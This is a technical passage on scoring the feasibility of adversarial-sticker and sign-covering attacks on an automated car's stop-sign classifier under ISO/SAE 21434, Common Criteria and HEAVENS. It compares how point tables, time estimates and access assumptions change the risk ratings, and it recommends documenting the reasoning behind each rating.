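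The window of opportunity is "easy" (1 point). In the Common Criteria method, this level means the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product. Access isn't unlimited, because somebody might see the attacker at the sign.

After the training, both analysts accept that the public code no longer reaches 50%, so someone has to design a better attack. Both assume this takes an expert (6 points). Neither changes the last three entries, because retraining a classifier doesn't make spare units harder to buy, signs harder to reach or stickers harder to print.

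The two analysts disagree only about time. The cautious analyst assumes that an expert could adapt the attack within a month and assigns 4 points. The optimistic analyst reasons that the success rate has fallen to an eighth, so the work must take eight times as long, or eight weeks instead of one. This estimate scores 17 points because it falls between one month and six.

The entire difference between 11 and 24 points comes from this untested claim about time. The static test measured how often an old attack failed, which doesn't show how long it takes to develop a new one. The cautious analyst's estimate of one month is also a guess, but it doesn't lower the feasibility rating.

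Even the old sticker would still work for some attackers. It has a 10% chance of causing a miss per drive-by, so an attacker who would accept any car of this type has a 95% chance of at least one miss after 29 independent drive-bys. On a busy road, that may take less than a day. For this attacker, the path still scores 5 points, the same as before the training.

The carmaker then hires an expert to attack the retrained classifier. After three weeks, the expert has a sticker that makes the car miss the sign on 35 of 50 runs, or 70%. Elapsed time now scores 4 points based on recorded work, and the total is 11. If the expert publishes the code, a proficient attacker can use it within a week, and the path's total returns to 5. If the expert also publishes a finished sticker that works on any stop sign, a layman can print it and put it up within a day, and the total falls to 1.

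The analyst should also check whether a less skilled attacker could succeed by taking longer. In the Common Criteria method, the factors can often substitute for each other, and evaluators use the less demanding combination when they rate exploitation. If a proficient attacker could adapt the attack in six months, that path would score 17 + 3 + 1 = 21 points. The expert's three-week path scores only 11, so it determines the rating.

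### The jump in elapsed time

An attack that needs an expert and an easy window has 7 points before the analyst adds points for time. The five time levels in the automotive table bring the total to 7, 8, 11, 24 or 26. Medium feasibility requires 14 to 19 points, so this attack can't have a medium rating, however long it takes.

The Common Criteria method has additional steps between one month and six months. The table below applies both sets of points for elapsed time to the expert's attack and uses the automotive names for the levels.

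| Claimed time | Automotive example values | Common Criteria time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 11: high | 11: high |
| 8 weeks | 24: low | 14: medium |
| 12 weeks | 24: low | 17: medium |
| 16 weeks | 24: low | 20: low |
| 7 months | 26: very low | 26: very low |

Even if the optimistic analyst's eight weeks were right, the finer steps would give medium feasibility instead of low.

*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, gives a third set of values, with 1 point for up to a month and 4 for up to six months, and attributes it to ISO/SAE 21434. With these values, eight weeks bring the total to 11 and feasibility is high, so the same eight-week claim can make feasibility low, medium or high depending on the table. The paper labels its table I.7, but the published standard has its example values in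 Annex G, so the paper may have used a draft. The values that Breier and Hou reproduce are the safer choice because they match those of the Common Criteria at both one month and six.

Another problem is that the feasibility levels have unequal widths. High feasibility covers 14 possible totals, medium covers 6 and low covers 5. The undefended classifier starts at 5 points, so a defence has to add 9 before the rating changes. The 6 points that the expert's work supports raise the total to 11, which is still rated high. The Common Criteria method splits this range at 10 points, so it would rate 5 as Basic and 11 as Enhanced-Basic. That would give the supplier some recognition for the training, at least until someone publishes the code.

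The Common Criteria method includes a warning that its values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting to the technology. It also lets evaluators choose intermediate values when a factor is close to a boundary. Because the values in ISO/SAE 21434 are only examples, a carmaker could adopt the monthly steps, but it should do so before it knows which ratings would change.

### Disagreement about the window

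The window of opportunity rating for the sticker path depends on what the analysts think the attacker needs access to. One analyst may consider only the sign, which anyone can reach for a few minutes at night, and choose "easy". Another may also consider how long the sticker has to stay in place unnoticed, and choose "moderate". A third may reason that an outsider has no access to the car, and choose "difficult".

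| Window | Undefended, public code | Expert's attack on the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (0) | 4: high | 10: high |
| Easy (1) | 5: high | 11: high |
| Moderate (4) | 8: high | 14: medium |
| Difficult (10) | 14: medium | 20: low |

For the retrained classifier, the choice of window of opportunity alone can change the feasibility rating from high to low. An analyst who chooses "difficult" for the undefended classifier would rate it as harder to attack than a colleague who chooses "easy" for the retrained one, and comparing their ratings would suggest that adversarial training makes attacks easier.

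"Difficult" is hard to defend here because the person with the sticker never touches the car. Breier and Hou assign that level to a third party who would have to remove a control unit from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed. An analyst who copies the level because both attackers are "third parties" adds 9 points for an obstacle that doesn't exist on this attack path.

This kind of disagreement also occurs in practice. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a car-parts supplier's trouble making feasibility ratings realistic and consistent in its first months of using the standard, and proposes more specific interpretations of the standard and additional examples. Breier and Hou cite this group's criticism of the window factor. They also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that the factor doesn't separate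 remote attacks from physical ones and who estimate it by simulation instead of expert judgement.

Analysts who use a simulation still have to define access. For the sticker, they can settle most of the disagreement by writing down what the attacker has to reach, how often and for how long. Here, the attacker has to reach the sign once, for a few minutes.

### A scheme without elapsed time

Leaving out time can avoid disputes about it. HEAVENS, an automotive risk model that many organisations use for their ratings, scores the other four factors from 0 to 3 and adds them up to get a threat level. Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether these threat levels could replace attack-potential ratings. They mapped totals of 0 to 3 to high feasibility, 4 to 6 to medium, 7 to 9 to low, and higher totals to very low.

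The attack-potential rating needed a value for time, which was set to half the sum of the other four factors. Across all 256 combinations of factor levels, the two ratings were equal in 189 cases. HEAVENS gave a higher feasibility in 55 and a lower one in 12, and the ratings reportedly never differed by more than one level.

Their own tables contradict the last claim. An attack that a layman can carry out with public information, but that needs a difficult window of opportunity and bespoke equipment, scores 3 + 2 = 5 points under HEAVENS, which is medium. Its attack-potential score, including 8.5 points for time, is 10 + 7 + 8.5 = 25.5, which is very low. The ratings are two levels apart, so the published counts need checking before anyone relies on them.

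An attack on the retrained classifier rates as high feasibility under both HEAVENS and the attack-potential method. In HEAVENS, expert skill scores 2 points and an easy window of opportunity scores 1, for a total of 3. The attack-potential score is 7 plus 3.5 for time, or 10.5. The optimistic analyst's score of 24 can't occur, because no one is allowed to enter eight weeks as the elapsed time.

Röttgermann and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it does keep unsupported claims about time out of the rating, but it would also exclude supported ones. If independent experts had worked on the classifier for five months before succeeding, HEAVENS would still rate the path as high. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show which analyst was right, because the comparison calculates the disputed factor from the others. Röttgermann and colleagues also expect different experts to choose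 different inputs for the remaining four factors, and no scoring system can remove that variation.

### Covering the sign

An attacker can make the car miss a stop sign by putting a bag over it, covering it with a picture of another sign, or knocking it over. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that these methods take far less effort and skill than an adversarial sticker. They require no knowledge of machine learning and work from every angle and in any light. They also work whenever the car could detect the sign, so the system's memory doesn't protect against them.

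A layman can cover a sign with a bag in minutes, so this path scores 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 point. It demands no more than the sticker path on any factor and can cause the same collision, so in Breier and Hou's terms it dominates the sticker path. They compare the level of each factor rather than adding up points, so this result holds whichever point table the analysts use.

Under the standard's example rule, the threat scenario has the feasibility of its easiest path. Its feasibility is therefore high before the adversarial training, after it, and under the optimistic analyst's rating of the sticker. With severe impact, the risk value is 5 in all three cases. The analysts' disagreement over 11 or 24 points does not change the scenario's ratings as long as a covered sign can cause the same damage.

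The carmaker's next step depends on whether it can stop the easier attack. Breier and Hou call dominance remediable if a control within the product's scope can remove the easier path or make it demanding enough that it no longer dominates. For example, the car could store the positions of stop signs on a map and slow down there even when it sees no sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that self-driving cars have to handle missing signs safely anyway, because signs blow over and some junctions lack a sign they should have.

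The analyst has to rate the sticker again once the car has such a map. A sticker that only hides the sign would probably fail too, because the map compensates for both attacks. If no available control can stop the easier attack, dominance is inherent. Breier and Hou also treat dominance as inherent when the manufacturer decides to retain the risk of the easier path. In either case, more robustness testing of the dominated path can't lower the scenario's risk.

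### When the sticker still matters

The dominance argument fails if the sticker can cause damage that covering the sign can't. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an experiment by Evtimov and colleagues in which stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". The laboratory test was stationary, so it doesn't show how a moving car would react. But a car that relies on its map when a covered sign gives it no reading might still act on a clear but wrong one, so the sticker could cause a collision that covering the sign couldn't.

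Before giving the sticker path its own rating on these grounds, the analyst should check whether an attacker could easily cause the same misreading another way. For example, taping a printed speed-limit sign over the stop sign also scores 1 point. The sticker then matters only if people would notice the printed sign and remove it too soon for the attack to work.

How long an attack goes unnoticed can also affect its feasibility. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* notes that a less visible attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer before anyone detects it. Suppose the attacker knows only that the car will pass sometime in the next two weeks, and that road workers remove a bag within a day but nobody removes a sticker. The sticker needs only one visit, but an attacker using bags has to cover the sign again every day, which means up to two weeks of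 effort (4 points) and a moderate window (4 points), for a total of 8.

Covering the sign no longer dominates the sticker, because it requires more access. But at 8 points its feasibility is still high, and so is the feasibility of the scenario as a whole. Robustness credit could lower the scenario's rating only if no other easy path remained and repeated covering became impractical, for example because the police watched the junction after the second bag. An analyst who finds that dominance fails therefore still has to rate the easier path.

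Deniability affects the feasibility rating only if discovery would stop the attack, in which case the analyst should count it once, under window of opportunity. An attacker who is afraid of being caught may prefer the sticker to the bag, but the bag is still easy to use.

### The record to keep

The optimistic analyst's mistake would have been easy to spot if the rating had included a record of how it was reached. Evaluators who use the Common Criteria method must document their estimates and reasons in the evaluation report. A record for a classifier needs five entries, filled in below for two of the ratings.

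| Entry | Optimistic rating: 24 points | Rating after the adaptive evaluation: 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Retrained model; public attack code; printed sticker; 5 misses in 50 drive-bys | Same model and road; attack designed for this model; 35 misses in 50 drive-bys |
| Capability assumed | Expert with a spare camera unit and a few minutes at the sign | The same |
| Effort spent | None on adapting the attack | One expert for three weeks |
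| Factor changed from the undefended case | Time from 1 to 17 points; expertise from 3 to 6 | Time from 1 to 4 points; expertise from 3 to 6 |
| Finding that would reverse the rating | An adapted attack that reaches 50% within a month | Evidence that the new sticker misses the 50% target in normal traffic and that better ones take over a month |

The empty effort entry shows that nobody had tested the claim about time. The last entry describes the experiment the carmaker should have paid for before it accepted the low rating.

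The test conditions should also include the model version, weather, speed, camera distance and angle, and what the testers counted as a miss. The record also has to name the point table, since eight weeks can lead to three different ratings depending on the table. The release of the new attack code would not reverse the 11-point rating, because it lowers the total to 5 and feasibility stays high.

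The comparison with covering the sign needs its own entry. The carmaker might write that it didn't investigate the sticker further because covering the sign causes the same damage with less effort. This reason holds only while the car depends on seeing the sign, so the carmaker should add that the sticker needs reassessment if the car gets a map or another fallback.

For hardware, Breier and Hou similarly record the reason for such a decision as a cybersecurity claim, together with the assumption whose failure would reopen it. They reopen a decision when the architecture or the relevant attackers change, when a new secret or security decision enters the inventory, or when someone publishes an attack on a component family in the product. For a classifier, every retraining should also reopen the decision. The manufacturer needs someone to watch for published attacks for as long as it supports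 the cars.
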